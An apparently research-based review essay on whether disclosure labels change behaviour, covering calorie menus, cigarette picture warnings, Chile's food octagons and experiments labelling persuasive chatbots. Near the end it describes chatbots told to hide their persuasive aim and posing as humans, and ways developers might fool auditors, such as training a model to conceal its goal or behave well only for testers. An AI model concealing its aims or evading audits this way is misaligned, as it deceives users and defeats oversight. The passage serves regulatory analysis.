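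The researchers found no evidence of a change in calories bought, which agrees with the customer survey, but their estimate is very imprecise. They estimated a 4% fall, with a margin of error from a 20% fall to a 12% rise. The average person in England bought 2,349 calories a week away from home, 922 of them from large chains. A 1.8% reduction at those chains would be about 17 calories a week, and the study could have missed an effect many times larger. It would also have missed any recipe changes, because the researchers had only one calorie figure for each product.

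The American evidence is a little more encouraging. Polden and colleagues cite a study of 104 restaurants in one fast-food franchise, where purchases fell by 54 calories per transaction after labelling, but they note that one franchise may not represent everywhere people eat out. Kalbus and colleagues cite a forecast for England in which obesity falls by only 0.31% over 20 years, even assuming a reduction of 47 calories a meal.

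Ben-Shahar and Schneider's view that people do not use disclosures fits about 94 of every 100 English customers. The other six still matter, and they mostly used the calorie number as intended. Customers' calorie guesses also improved, which is a success of a kind for someone who supports labels because diners have a right to the information, but the English government introduced the rule to reduce obesity.

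### Pictures on cigarette packs

Most experiments on cigarette warnings compare warnings that include a picture with text-only warnings, so they measure the effect of adding a picture and provide little evidence about the effect of the warning as a whole.

*Pictorial cigarette pack warnings* (Noar, Hall and colleagues, 2015) combined 37 experiments comparing picture warnings with text warnings, with 33,613 participants in 16 countries. Pictures did better than text on 12 of 17 outcomes. They held attention for longer, provoked stronger emotions, made attitudes to smoking more negative, and strengthened intentions to quit or not to start.

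Only one of the 37 experiments measured smoking itself. It had 56 smokers, and the pictures made no difference to their smoking. Researchers probably measure intentions instead because a short session at a computer is enough to ask people whether they plan to quit, while finding out whether they do takes weeks.

In 2012, an American appeals court ruled against nine picture warnings proposed by the Food and Drug Administration, saying the agency had "not provided a shred of evidence" that such warnings reduce smoking. Brewer, Hall and colleagues (2016) tested whether they do in *Effect of Pictorial Cigarette Pack Warnings on Changes in Smoking Behavior*. They recruited 2,149 adult smokers in California and North Carolina, who brought about a week's supply of cigarettes to each of four weekly visits. Staff stuck warnings on the packs while the smokers filled in surveys. Half of the smokers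 got a text warning on the side, like the ones already on American packs. The other half got a picture of the harm smoking does, with text, across the top half of the front and back.

The picture warnings led more people to stop smoking, at least briefly. Over the four weeks, 40% of the picture group stopped for at least a day in an attempt to quit, compared with 34% of the text group. By the end, 5.7% of the picture group had gone at least a week without smoking, compared with 3.8% of the text group.

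This is much better evidence than a stated intention, but it has weaknesses. The researchers relied on smokers' own accounts, and some smokers may have guessed what the study was for. The volunteers may also have been keener to quit than most smokers, since about 26% of them had tried in the month before. The picture warnings were bigger and more prominently placed than the text warnings, which may explain part of their effect.

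Brewer and colleagues compare the extra six attempts per hundred with the effect of an American television and print campaign featuring former smokers, which raised quit attempts by 3.7 percentage points. That increase meant an estimated 1.64 million more attempts and 220,000 people who stopped smoking. A warning on every pack would reach even more smokers and, after the lawsuits ended, would cost very little.

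### A warning that taught smokers almost nothing

When asked at the end of the trial how likely smoking was to harm them, both groups gave the same average answer, 3.4 on a five-point scale. The pictures therefore didn't produce these results by making smoking seem more dangerous.

In *Understanding Why Pictorial Cigarette Pack Warnings Increase Quit Attempts*, Brewer, Parada and colleagues (2019) went back to the data to find out why the pictures had worked. The pictures had changed almost none of the smokers' beliefs or attitudes, and changes in how risky smoking seemed explained none of the effect. But the pictures had drawn more attention, provoked more unpleasant feelings such as fear and disgust, and started more conversations, and these reactions helped to account for the extra quit attempts. Smokers with picture warnings also tried harder to avoid looking at them, and this avoidance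 was associated with more attempts to quit.

The finding that beliefs barely changed is solid, because it comes from comparing two randomly assigned groups. The explanation is less certain, because the researchers could randomly assign warnings but not disgust or conversations. Those reactions may be more common in smokers who are about to quit anyway.

Even so, the result fits poorly with a simple theory in which people learn a fact from a label, change their beliefs and then act. Smokers already knew that smoking was dangerous. The picture seems to have worked as an unpleasant reminder each time they reached for the pack, about 600 times a month for someone who smokes 20 a day. Bubb similarly suggests that a calorie count may work as a reminder, although a number on a menu is far less upsetting than a picture of disease.

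*The effectiveness of graphic health warnings on tobacco products* (Pang, Saleme and colleagues, 2021), a review of 35 studies that followed people over time, did find that warnings increase perceived harm. But it defined perceived harm broadly enough to include thinking about the risks. The smokers in Brewer's trial also thought about the harms more, although they did not rate them as more likely. Warnings can also teach people new facts. In one of the reviewed studies, Australian smokers became more likely to know that smoking causes blindness after a warning about it appeared on packs.

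Text-only warnings may do very little once people know the danger. *Little Cigar and Cigarillo Graphic Health Warnings and Quitting Behaviors* reports a trial that randomly assigned 1,029 adults who used small cigars to graphic warnings, text warnings or no warning. After 21 days, about 40% of the graphic-warning group reported an attempt to quit, compared with about 30% of each of the other two groups. Intentions to quit followed the same pattern.

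### Two trials that seem to disagree

Strong, Pierce and colleagues (2021) got a less encouraging result in *Effect of Graphic Warning Labels on Cigarette Packs on US Smokers’ Cognitions*. They recruited 357 daily smokers in San Diego who were not ready to quit and sold them cigarettes through a website for three months. One group got packs with Australian picture warnings, including a gangrenous foot. Another group got blank packs, and the rest got their usual American packs.

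Smokers with the picture warnings thought about quitting more than those with ordinary packs and found their cigarettes less satisfying. But they did not smoke less than the other groups. After three months, 5.5% had gone 30 days without a cigarette, compared with 4.7% of those with ordinary packs. Every group had cut down by about two cigarettes a day, and saliva tests for cotinine, a substance the body makes from nicotine, found no difference between the groups.

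The same team did find one change in behaviour, reported in *Effect of Graphic Warning Labels on Cigarette Pack–Hiding Behavior Among Smokers* (Pierce, Kealey and colleagues, 2022). Among smokers whose packs carried picture warnings, the share who hid their packs at least some of the time rose from 41% to 57%. A month after going back to ordinary packs, they hid them no more than before. The team found no effect on smoking over 12 months of follow-up.

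These results are easier to reconcile with Brewer's once the two trials are side by side.

| | Brewer and colleagues (2016) | Strong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| **Participants** | 2,149 smokers in two groups | 357 smokers in three groups |
| **Readiness to quit** | Mixed, and 26% had tried in the previous month | Not ready to quit |
| **Time with the warnings** | Four weeks | Three months |
| **Exposure** | Packs carried the warnings about 85% of the time | About half of participants' cigarettes came from other packs |
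| **Behaviour measured** | Any quit attempt of a day or more, and a week without smoking | Thirty days without smoking, and cigarettes per day |
| **Check on smokers' answers** | None | Saliva tests for about two-thirds of participants |

The trials measured different outcomes. Stopping for a day is much easier than stopping for a month, and a picture could lead many people to try to quit without helping them stay off cigarettes. In Brewer's trial, the pictures led six more people per hundred to try, but only two more per hundred to stop for a week. If some of those extra quitters started smoking again in the following weeks, there would be little difference after a month.

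The San Diego trial was also too small to find an effect like that. A standard calculation suggests that reliably detecting a rise from 3.8% to 5.7% takes about 2,000 smokers in each group, and Strong and colleagues had fewer than 130. About six people quit in one group and about five in the other, which is compatible with anything from a large reduction in quitting to a large increase. The results for cigarettes per day are more informative. The difference between picture packs and ordinary packs was 0.2 cigarettes a day, and the data make a reduction of more than two unlikely.

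Readiness to quit probably matters too. A reminder is more useful to someone who half wants to quit than to someone who doesn't plan to. Strong and colleagues note that intending to change is rarely enough with an addiction. This explanation is plausible, but neither trial tested it by giving the same warnings to smokers who were ready to quit and smokers who weren't.

The longer trial gave people more time to relapse, and perhaps to get used to the pictures. The researchers also texted every participant twice a day with questions about smoking, and thoughts of quitting rose in all three groups. The texts reminded even smokers with ordinary packs about their smoking, which may have reduced the difference the pictures made.

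Neither trial can show what happens when every pack in a country carries a picture for years. Analyses of national statistics conflict. Strong and colleagues cite one of Canadian data in which smoking fell after picture warnings arrived and another of 60 countries that found no link between the warnings and smoking. Governments often raise taxes or restrict smoking in public around the same time, which makes the effect of the warnings hard to isolate. The evidence is strong that pictures change attention and intentions, fairly good that they prompt more attempts to quit, and weak on whether many people stop for good.

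### What carries over to persuasion

None of these studies involved AI, so they can only support predictions about labels on chatbots. The safest prediction is that most people will not notice or use a label in ordinary life. Almost everyone shown the AI-source label in the British chatbot experiment remembered it, but fewer than a third of customers in English restaurants noticed legally required calorie information.

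The chatbot experiment also isn't directly comparable with the figures for calories bought or cigarettes given up, because it measured stated opinion. The intent disclosure halved the attitude shift, which looks much larger than a 1.8% change in calories but should be compared with Noar's findings on attitudes and intentions. Judging by the tobacco evidence, the effect on what people later buy or how they vote would probably be smaller, and researchers would need thousands of participants to measure it.

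The gap between intention and behaviour matters less when a label is meant to protect people's opinions. Someone who recognises a misleading argument and keeps her own view of a policy has been protected even if she never votes, whereas a smoker who resolves to quit but doesn't has gained nothing for her health. The gap may also be smaller for a label on a shopping assistant than for a cigarette warning, because addiction makes it unusually hard for smokers to act on their intentions, while a person who decides not to buy a pair of running shoes only has to close the window.

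The effect of picture warnings is much harder to copy because it seems to depend on disgust, repetition and a danger that smokers already believe in. A banner in a chat window can provide the repetition, but "You are talking to an AI system" does not cause disgust or remind most people of any harm. It is more like the plain text warnings on small cigars, which did no better than no warning. An intent disclosure is closer to the Australian warning about blindness, which gave smokers new information.

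A chatbot can also dispute its own label, for example by dismissing it as a legal formality. A smoker who sees a picture of a diseased foot may look away or hide the pack, but the pack cannot tell him that the picture is exaggerated. In Brewer's trial, conversations about the warnings were among the reactions associated with quitting, and presumably most were with friends and relatives who wanted the smoker to stop, whereas a chatbot user can most easily ask the chatbot itself about a label.

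An AI label's success is also harder to judge than a cigarette warning's, because a smaller attitude shift could mean either that people resisted manipulation or that they dismissed accurate evidence. A better test would give some people a chatbot that argues honestly and others one that misleads them, add the same label to both, and check whether the label reduces the misleading chatbot's influence more than the honest one's.

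## How food warnings changed shoppers and manufacturers

Most calorie experiments have people choose from a fixed menu, so they cannot show whether a label also leads companies to change what they sell. Fung, Graham and Weil think many successful disclosure rules work by prompting such changes. Chile is an unusually good place to test their view because its food warnings apply nationwide and researchers have detailed records of what shoppers bought and what manufacturers put in their food.

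### Chile's black octagons

Chile's Congress approved the labelling law in 2012, and the first labels became compulsory in June 2016. The law requires a black octagon on the front of packaged food that is high in sugar, sodium, saturated fat or calories. Each has its own octagon, so a product can carry up to four.

A product gets an octagon when it exceeds a set limit per 100 grams or 100 millilitres. The government tightened the limits in three stages, which it announced in advance. The table shows the limits for sugar and calories.

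| Limit per 100 g or 100 ml | From June 2016 | From June 2018 | From June 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sugar in solid food** | 22.5 g | 15 g | 10 g |
| **Sugar in drinks and other liquids** | 6 g | 5 g | 5 g |
| **Calories in solid food** | 350 | 300 | 275 |
| **Calories in drinks and other liquids** | 100 | 80 | 70 |

Cookies and bread have to meet the same standard. Foods with no added sugar, sodium or saturated fat are exempt, so plain oats carry no warning even though they exceed the calorie limit.

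Barahona, Otero and colleagues (2025), in *Food Labeling Policies*, measured how the labels affected shopping, using records from Walmart, which accounts for more than 40% of supermarket sales in Chile. They followed about 524,000 regular customers from May 2015 to March 2018, so the data cover only the first stage. The sugar customers bought per dollar spent fell by 9%, from 27.3 to 24.9 grams, and calories per dollar fell by 6%, from 488 to 457. Both falls came soon after the labels appeared and lasted through the end of the data.

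These changes are large compared with the 1.8% reduction per meal in the Cochrane review, but they are harder to attribute to the labels. The law took effect across Chile at once, so the researchers had no unlabelled region for comparison. The law also restricted advertising to children and banned sales of labelled foods in schools, and these measures may account for part of the fall.

### Labels that told shoppers something new

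After the labels were introduced, shoppers switched from one breakfast cereal to another rather than to eggs or fruit. Sales of labelled cereals fell by 26% relative to unlabelled ones, while cereal's share of breakfast spending stayed at 9.9%. The relative fall for soft drinks was only 10%, and there was no clear change for burgers or for sweets sold at the checkout.

These percentages measure the gap between labelled and unlabelled products, so they overstate the fall in purchases of labelled ones. If everyone who gave up a labelled soft drink bought an unlabelled one instead, a 10% gap would mean that purchases of labelled drinks fell by about 5% and purchases of unlabelled drinks rose by about 5%.

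To find out why cereals lost more than soft drinks, Barahona and colleagues asked 1,500 people to estimate what various products contained. They ran the survey in Argentina in 2019 because it had a similar food market but no warning labels yet. The correlation between people's average guesses and the true values was 0.94 for sugar in soft drinks, where 1 would be a perfect match, and 0.23 for calories in cereals. Most people know that ordinary cola is full of sugar and diet cola is not, but they find it hard to tell a low-calorie cereal from a high-calorie one.

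Cereals also differ from soft drinks in how their sugar content varies. It varies gradually, so a shopper can easily find a similar cereal with a little less, while most soft drinks are either fully sweetened or diet. Comparing cereals with one another avoids this difference. In an earlier paper, *Equilibrium Effects of Food Labeling Policies*, Barahona, Otero and Otero (2023) found that sales of cereals that people had wrongly believed to be low in sugar and calories fell 40% relative to unlabelled cereals and did not recover. Sales of cereals that people already knew to be sugary or high in calories fell only slightly and temporarily. Both groups sat on the same shelves and carried the same octagons, so the difference probably comes from what shoppers had believed.

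A label like Chile's therefore changes what people buy mainly when it tells them something they did not know and they can switch to a similar product. Picture warnings on cigarettes are a partial exception. They taught smokers little, but they provoke fear and disgust, which Chile's plain octagon is unlikely to do.

The octagons often didn't help shoppers choose between similar products. Categories in which nearly every product or almost none had a label made up 59% of spending on the foods the law covers. Someone choosing between chocolate bars, for example, couldn't use the labels to find a healthier one, and already knew that chocolate was sugary.

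### Why yogurt changed and cookies did not

Before the law, the sugar content of Chilean juices and cereals showed no pattern around the future limits. By 2018, many products had moved to just below the limits, a pattern economists call bunching. A cereal with 22 grams of sugar is hardly healthier than one with 23, so a cluster just under the 22.5-gram limit is good evidence that manufacturers were trying to avoid the label.

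Manufacturers' responses depended on the food. Barahona and colleagues found that, among products over the sugar limit, manufacturers brought virtually all the yogurts below it but only about 5% of the cookies. The main reason seems to be cost. A yogurt maker can replace sugar with a cheap sweetener and keep much the same taste. In a cookie, sugar also provides bulk, and a cookie made without it may crumble.

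Manufacturers were also more likely to change products that were only slightly over the limit, and they have more reason to do so when a label would greatly reduce sales. Coca-Cola reformulated regular Fanta and Sprite in September 2017 to remove their sugar warnings. The recipes of some other soft drinks stayed the same, probably because their makers already sold sugar-free versions.

Stricter limits brought further changes. In *Changes in the critical nutrient content of packaged foods and beverages* (2025), Rebolledo, Ferrer-Rosende and colleagues used photographs of thousands of packets from shops in Santiago, taken between 2015 and early 2020. They applied the final, strictest limits to every year to make the years comparable. The share of best-selling products over at least one limit fell from 70.8% before the law to 52.5% in 2020. The share of yogurts over the sugar limit fell from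 33% before the law to 23% in early 2019 and zero a year later. Sweet baked goods barely changed, and 98% were still over at least one limit at the end.

More surprisingly, the share of breakfast cereals over the final sugar limit fell from 84% to 43%, even though sugar provides bulk in cereals too. New products replacing old ones could account for some of that drop, because Rebolledo and colleagues did not follow the same products over time. Cereal makers may also have had more to lose than cookie makers, because the label had exposed some supposedly healthy cereals, and so accepted a more difficult recipe.

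Reformulation can improve one nutrient and worsen another. Barahona and colleagues say that manufacturers who cut one nutrient usually improved others too, but in their own figures, solid foods that dropped below the sugar limit gained an average of about 206 milligrams of sodium per 100 grams. Manufacturers also used more artificial sweeteners. The law encouraged them to get under four specific limits, and they had no comparable reason to improve anything else.

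Reformulation also affects where a government should set a limit. In the cereal study, Barahona and colleagues built a mathematical model of how shoppers choose and how manufacturers set prices and recipes. In the model, the labels benefited consumers 70% more when manufacturers could change recipes than when neither recipes nor prices could change, even after allowing for the higher prices of healthier cereals. A government that only wanted to inform shoppers would put the limit where it best separated healthy cereals from unhealthy ones, but one that also wanted better recipes would set it lower, which in the model cut sugar by a further 38%. The exact figures depend on the model's assumptions about how people weigh taste, price and health, but the most informative limit may not be the one that improves products most.

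### How much of the change came from companies

If labels work mainly by getting companies to change their products, reformulation should account for most of the fall in sugar, at least where it is cheap. Drinks are a good test because sweeteners can easily replace their sugar.

Sehgal, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *Immediate Beverage Reformulation and Sustained Consumer Behavior Change*, analyzed the drinks that more than 2,800 Chilean households bought from 2015 to mid-2019. Sugar from these drinks fell from 17.1 grams per person per day before the law to 11.2 grams in its second stage, a 35% drop. The researchers then estimated how much sugar would have fallen if only one thing had changed, such as the recipes or the amount people bought.

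In the first stage, companies and shoppers contributed about equally. New recipes removed 1.1 grams of sugar a day, and people buying smaller quantities removed 1.2 grams. In the second stage, new recipes removed only 0.3 grams more, while switching to other drinks removed 1.1 and buying less removed 0.8. Over the whole period, changes in recipes and in the range of products on sale explain about 26% of the fall, and shoppers' decisions explain about 47%. The rest comes from combinations of the two, such as when a drink's sugar was cut and more people bought it.

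Companies did respond, so even people who never looked at an octagon drank less sugar. But shoppers' choices accounted for more of the reduction, even in a category where reformulation is cheap. This is a problem for any theory in which companies cause most of the change while customers barely react. It fits the action cycle better, because the cycle depends on customers reacting first.

The timing also fits the action cycle. The government had settled the details of the limits by June 2015, a year before the first labels appeared. Yet Sehgal and colleagues cite a study showing that manufacturers reformulated fewer than 2% of products in that time to avoid the labels. Chilean food companies mostly waited, unlike the American chemical companies that cut pollution before the public had reacted to a new reporting rule.

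The split between companies and shoppers is more reliable than the claim that labels caused the whole 35% fall. A tax on sugary drinks had begun in 2014, the advertising rules tightened along with the limits, and the study has no comparison group. The effect of these measures on Chileans' weight is also unclear. *Changes in Children's Adherence to Sustainable Healthy Diets* reports childhood obesity rates of 24.6% in 2016 and 23.3% in 2023, but many things besides food labels affect obesity rates over seven years.

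### Trans fat, health stars, menus and salt

*Front-of-Package Nutrition Labeling and Its Impact on Food Industry Practices* (Ganderats-Fuentes and Morgan, 2023) reviewed 39 studies of how manufacturers respond to front-of-package labels. Nearly all the studies that looked for reformulation in response to interpretive labels found it, but two studies of labels that gave only numbers did not. Mandatory labels had larger and more consistent effects than voluntary ones.

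American trans fat labelling appears to have changed products without a prominent warning. The 2006 rule only added a number to the Nutrition Facts box on the back or side of the packet. *Trends in Trans Fatty Acids Reformulations of US Supermarket and Brand-Name Foods* (Otite, Jacobson and colleagues, 2013) followed 270 products that contained at least half a gram of trans fat per serving in 2007. By 2011, manufacturers had reduced the trans fat in 66% of them, and the average had fallen by 49%, from 1.9 grams per serving to 0.9.

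One likely explanation is that the rule contained a threshold. Manufacturers may print "0 g" on any product with less than half a gram of trans fat per serving, and shoppers need no nutritional training to understand a zero. Of the 178 products that improved, 146 got below half a gram, but half of those still contained partially hydrogenated oil, the main source of trans fat. Products that stayed above half a gram averaged as much trans fat in 2011 as in 2007. Progress also slowed, from a 30% cut in the first year to 3% in the last, presumably because manufacturers had changed the easiest recipes first. Manufacturers also faced other pressures, including local restrictions on trans fat and growing evidence that it harms the heart, so labelling probably wasn't the only cause of the decline.

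Australia and New Zealand let manufacturers choose whether to display the Health Star Rating, which scores food from half a star to five stars. *The impact of voluntary front-of-pack nutrition labelling on packaged food reformulation* (Bablani, Ni Mhurchu and colleagues, 2020) compared products that adopted the stars with products that didn't. More than 35% of products that earned four or more stars displayed them, compared with fewer than 15% of those that earned two or less. Adopting the label was associated with a 4% cut in sodium in New Zealand and 1.4% in Australia, and with even smaller changes in sugar. Unhealthy products improved most when they carried the stars, but their makers usually left the stars off, so a voluntary label has the least effect on the products that most need to change.

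England's calorie labelling rule of April 2022 did not define how many calories were too many for a dish. *Changes in energy content of menu items at out-of-home food outlets* (Essman, Burgoine and colleagues, 2025) compared the online menus of 78 chains in September 2021 and September 2022. The average item fell from 445 calories to 436. Calories did not change in dishes that stayed on the menu, so the drop came from restaurants removing items that averaged 458 calories and adding items that averaged 434. Burgers fell by 103 calories on average, but sandwiches rose by 88. The researchers had no sales figures, so they could not tell whether customers ordered the lighter dishes.

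Since 2016, New York City has required chain restaurants to print a salt-shaker icon beside any dish with at least 2,300 milligrams of sodium, the recommended limit for a whole day. *Sodium content of menu items in New York City chain restaurants* (Sisti, Prasad and colleagues, 2023) compared menus at 13 chains before enforcement began and less than a year after. Average sodium had not fallen, and neither had the number of dishes that needed the icon. *Changes in consumer purchasing patterns at New York City chain restaurants* (Prasad, Jasek and colleagues, 2023) examined receipts from the city and from nearby Yonkers, which had no such rule, and found no significant drop in how many customers bought a high-sodium dish. At table-service restaurants, the sodium in the average purchase fell more in New York than in Yonkers, but the researchers could not explain why.

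Less than a year may be too short for a restaurant chain to change its recipes, and national chains have little reason to change them for one city. The threshold was also poorly set to encourage change. Only 7% of items at quick-service chains reached it, so most of their food needed no change to avoid the icon. At table-service chains, combination meals averaged about 3,000 milligrams of sodium, and a typical one would have needed almost a quarter less to avoid the icon. *How Salty Is Too Salty?* (Hill, Nara and colleagues, 2024) has since examined how many dishes would reach lower thresholds, down to 20% of a day's sodium.

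### What the same mechanism would need in AI

In Chile, sugar was easy to measure, the limits were clear, outsiders could check the contents of a packet, and many manufacturers could comply cheaply. A label meant to improve persuasive AI would need equivalents of all four conditions, though this is an inference, since none of these studies involved AI.

Deciding what to measure may be the hardest of these. A limit on how much a chatbot changes people's attitudes would count against a chatbot that gives good reasons. Measuring how often a chatbot makes false claims, or denies having a goal when a user asks, would make more sense. A simpler test is whether the operator's written instructions tell the chatbot to hide its purpose, as they did in the British chatbot experiment.

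A developer can't avoid an AI-source label by improving its chatbot, because the label has no threshold. Suppose a regulator required a prominent warning on any shopping assistant that made false claims about products in more than 2% of test conversations. A developer whose assistant did so in 3% would have a good reason to improve it, while a developer at 30% might accept the warning, as most cookie makers did. The regulator could start with a loose limit and tighten it on dates announced in advance.

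Such a warning would affect users only if it surprised them. Before deciding what to label, regulators could check this at low cost by adapting the Argentine survey to ask people how honest they think various assistants are. Users would also need an alternative. Someone who sees a warning on one shopping assistant can try another, just as a shopper can choose a different cereal. A voter who gets a message from a campaign's chatbot can end the conversation, but has no equivalent chatbot to switch to.

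Labels can be inaccurate when nobody checks them, as English menus show. For *Accuracy of menu calorie labelling in the England out-of-home food sector*, Finlay, Jones and colleagues (2025) bought dishes from 60 outlets and sent them to a laboratory. In their main analysis, the stated calories for 35% of dishes were wrong by more than the 20% that official guidance allows. Restaurants overstated calories more often than they understated them, which looks more like carelessness than cheating. The guidance does not tell enforcement officers to test accuracy.

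A chatbot is harder to test than food because its responses vary from user to user. Testers would have to pose as ordinary users, or an operator could make its chatbot behave well only for testers. If a chatbot misleads people in 1% of conversations, a tester needs about 300 conversations to have a 95% chance of catching it at least once (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). Testers would also have to pose as lonely or frightened people to catch a chatbot that misleads only users who seem that way.

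Operators would probably decide which tactics to drop based on what dropping them would cost. Deleting an instruction to hide the goal takes a few seconds, and if the chatbot sells just as many shoes without it, the operator has good reason to delete it, like a yogurt maker replacing sugar with sweetener. But if invented shortages are what make people buy, the operator may prefer to keep them and carry the warning, as a cookie maker might keep the sugar. A label could therefore remove the manipulative tactics that hardly affect sales and leave the most profitable ones in place. The British experiment can't show whether hiding the goal affects sales, because every group talked to a chatbot with the same instructions.

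Companies might also respond by making persuasion harder to classify. Some "0 g" foods still contained trans fat, and in Brazil trans fat became harder to spot in ingredient lists. *Trans-Fat Labeling in Packaged Foods Sold in Brazil* compares packaged foods from 2010 and 2013, before and after the country tightened its rules on trans-fat-free claims. Manufacturers used fewer ingredients that might contain trans fat, but their ingredient lists also moved from specific names towards vaguer ones such as "vegetable fat".

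An AI developer has more room to do this. It could train the model to hide the goal and delete the written instruction to hide it, so that an auditor who read the instructions would find nothing wrong. It could replace false claims with true but one-sided ones, which are much harder to count. It could also spread the pressure over twenty short chats, each within the limit for a single conversation. Users might then be worse off than with no labels at all, because they could assume that a system without a warning was safe.

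Testing how a system behaves over weeks of use, instead of reading its instructions, would make these tricks harder, though it would cost more. Regulators should also start measuring before any label takes effect. Researchers could recognise the bunching in Chile because they knew how much sugar the products had contained in early 2016. Without similar records for AI, a regulator who found many chatbots just below a limit could not tell whether their developers had improved them, learned to pass the test, or left them unchanged.

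## Whether naming the AI, or its aim, weakens its persuasion

Food and tobacco research can only suggest how people might respond to an AI label, but several teams have put labels on AI arguments and measured what people believed afterwards. Most tested AI-source labels, the kind new laws usually require. The teams largely agree that such a label does little to reduce an argument's persuasiveness, but they disagree more about how it affects trust.

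### The same argument with different authors

*Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) reports the full results of the American experiment described earlier, which had 1,601 participants. The GPT-4o arguments moved opinion by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Of the participants who saw a label naming either an AI or a human expert, 92% believed it.

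Most of these readers learned something new from the AI label, unlike those in the British chatbot experiment. In the group that saw no label, only 31% thought an AI had written the text, while 39% thought a person had and the rest were unsure. Yet the AI-label group's views shifted just 0.1 points more than the unlabelled group's, with a margin of error from 1.7 points less to 2 points more. The experiment could have missed a label that changed the total shift by about a sixth, but not one that halved it.

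People who saw the AI label shifted their views about 1 point less than people who saw the human label, a gap that could easily be chance. When the researchers left out participants who did not believe their label, the gap grew to 1.8 points, just short of statistical significance. Among older participants it was 3.1 points. These gaps matter less for policy, because most proposals would leave human writing unlabelled, but they may mean that some people find an argument less persuasive when they think an AI wrote it.

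The label's wording may have helped the AI persuade readers, since "an expert AI model trained in U.S. policy" sounds more impressive than "AI-generated". The researchers had also corrected the factual errors in the text, which may have helped too. They expect a label might weaken personal appeals more, because it matters more who is speaking.

Earlier research often suggested that AI labels have stronger effects. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of that research, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments labelled as AI-written significantly less persuasive than identical arguments credited to humans. But Gallegos and colleagues measured whether people changed their minds. The two measures can differ because a reader can judge an argument weak because an AI wrote it and still be partly convinced by it.

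### When people think the chatbot is human

An AI-source label might matter more when people would otherwise believe they were talking to a person. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, tested this with 955 people who believed a conspiracy theory or some other claim that experts reject. GPT-4o argued against the belief for two rounds. The researchers told some participants they were talking to an AI and others they were talking to an expert.

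Confidence in the conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points out of 100, and confidence in the other claims fell by about 5. The drops did not differ significantly between people told they were talking to an AI and people told the AI was a human expert. When people in the "expert" group described the conversation afterwards, 45% clearly thought their partner was human, 21% suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. Leaving out those who suspected an AI did not change the result.

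*Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) found, by contrast, that an AI was less persuasive when people knew it was an AI. The researchers recruited people with negative views of Covid vaccines and had Claude Sonnet 4 argue with each of them against a Covid conspiracy theory they believed. Confidence in the theory fell by 7 points among people who knew they were talking to an AI, and by about 13 among those who thought they were talking to a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. To make the human identities believable, the researchers added delays and spelling mistakes and ran the study only during office hours.

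The true gap is probably smaller. Ballot and colleagues excluded 87 people, about a third of the "human" group, because they doubted that their partner was human. People who doubt a false identity may also be harder to persuade. If those 87 had been included and none had changed their minds, the average fall in the "human" group would have been just under 9 points, less than 2 points more than in the AI group.

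The topic and the date may also explain some of the disagreement. Ballot and colleagues suggest that people pay more attention to the source when their health is at stake, and that bad experiences with chatbots have made the public warier. Their participants rated the AI as less neutral than the supposed human, although the same model wrote in both cases. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* cites a broader 2023 review by Huang and Wang, covering 121 experiments with almost 54,000 people, whose results are closer to Boissin's. AI and human communicators were equally good at changing attitudes and behaviour, though AI was worse at changing intentions.

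Even on Ballot's figures, more than half of the chatbot's influence remained when it was honestly labelled as an AI. The results give more support to a rule against chatbots posing as humans than to the idea that disclosing they are AIs protects people. An operator that could make its chatbot several points more persuasive by calling it a trainee journalist has a reason to do so.

### What the British experiment rules out

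Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested something closer to what the EU now requires. They labelled a live chatbot with a card that carried the European Commission's "AI generated" badge and said that the conversation partner was "an AI chatbot, not a person". Participants had to keep the card open for at least ten seconds. Of the 1,500 participants, 494 saw this card, 497 saw a longer version with the intent disclosure, and 509 saw no notice. All then exchanged two to six rounds of messages with the same chatbot.

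Opinion moved by 12.6 points with no notice and 13.1 with the AI-source label. A non-significant difference like this can mean that a label has no effect, or that the study was too small to detect one. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr used an equivalence test to tell these apart. Before collecting any data, they set bounds of 3.7 points in either direction. Separate tests then ruled out both a reduction and an increase in persuasion larger than that.

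The bounds were fairly wide, since 3.7 points is almost 30% of the shift in the group with no notice, but the estimate was more precise. After allowing for differences between the 60 issues, the researchers put the label's effect at 0.06 points, with a 90% confidence interval from -2 to 2 points. The label therefore probably cut persuasion by about a sixth at most, almost the same limit as in the American experiment. It also made no meaningful difference to how warmly people felt towards the chatbot or how manipulative they found it.

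This is probably because almost everyone already knew they were talking to an AI, so the label was as uninformative as a Chilean sugar warning on a cereal that shoppers already knew was sugary. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr do not extend their conclusion to social media posts, where people may not know who or what wrote them. Gallegos's readers were in roughly that position, and the label did not make the message less persuasive to them either, at least when it was a written argument.

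### What the intent disclosure added

A highlighted warning on the longer card read, "This chatbot is instructed to change your opinion." The card also listed the position the chatbot would argue for and the methods it would use, disclosed that it had been told to hide its aim, and showed the start of its actual instructions.

With this card, the shift fell to 6.3 points. The researchers estimate that the added disclosure reduced persuasion by 6.8 points, with a margin of error from 4.4 to 9.3. The reduction was similar on the issues where they expected people to be easiest to persuade (7.6 points) and on the rest (6.2). They also estimate a reduction on all 60 issues, but their method pulls the estimates for individual issues towards the average, which makes such a consistent result more likely. They found no sign that the disclosure worked differently on people who initially opposed the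 policy.

People who saw the intent disclosure wrote slightly more messages and spent longer in the conversation than those who saw no notice, so they did not resist simply by leaving. They rated the chatbot about 5 points colder on a 100-point scale and found the conversation more manipulative, but they still moved towards its position.

The card combined several pieces of information, so the experiment cannot show which mattered. The order to hide the aim may have been the most damaging, because it makes even a factual argument look underhand. If a campaign told its chatbot to be open about its purpose, the card would be much less alarming and the chatbot might lose less influence. Researchers could measure the separate effects by putting the goal, the method and the concealment on different cards. A sponsorship label on a shopping chatbot would reveal less than any of these cards, since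 it names the sponsor but not the chatbot's instructions.

The card was also accurate, because the researchers wrote both it and the chatbot's instructions. A real operator might prefer a line such as "helps you explore the evidence", and nobody has tested whether a bland but technically accurate summary works as well as quoting the instructions verbatim.

In the experiment, each participant had only one conversation and reported a final opinion minutes after seeing the warning. Some may have understated how far they had moved, since it is more embarrassing to admit that a chatbot changed your mind after being warned that it would try. In ordinary life, the disclosure's largest effect may be that people close the window before the argument starts, but the experiment could not measure this because participants had to complete two rounds.

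### Older research on warnings and defaults

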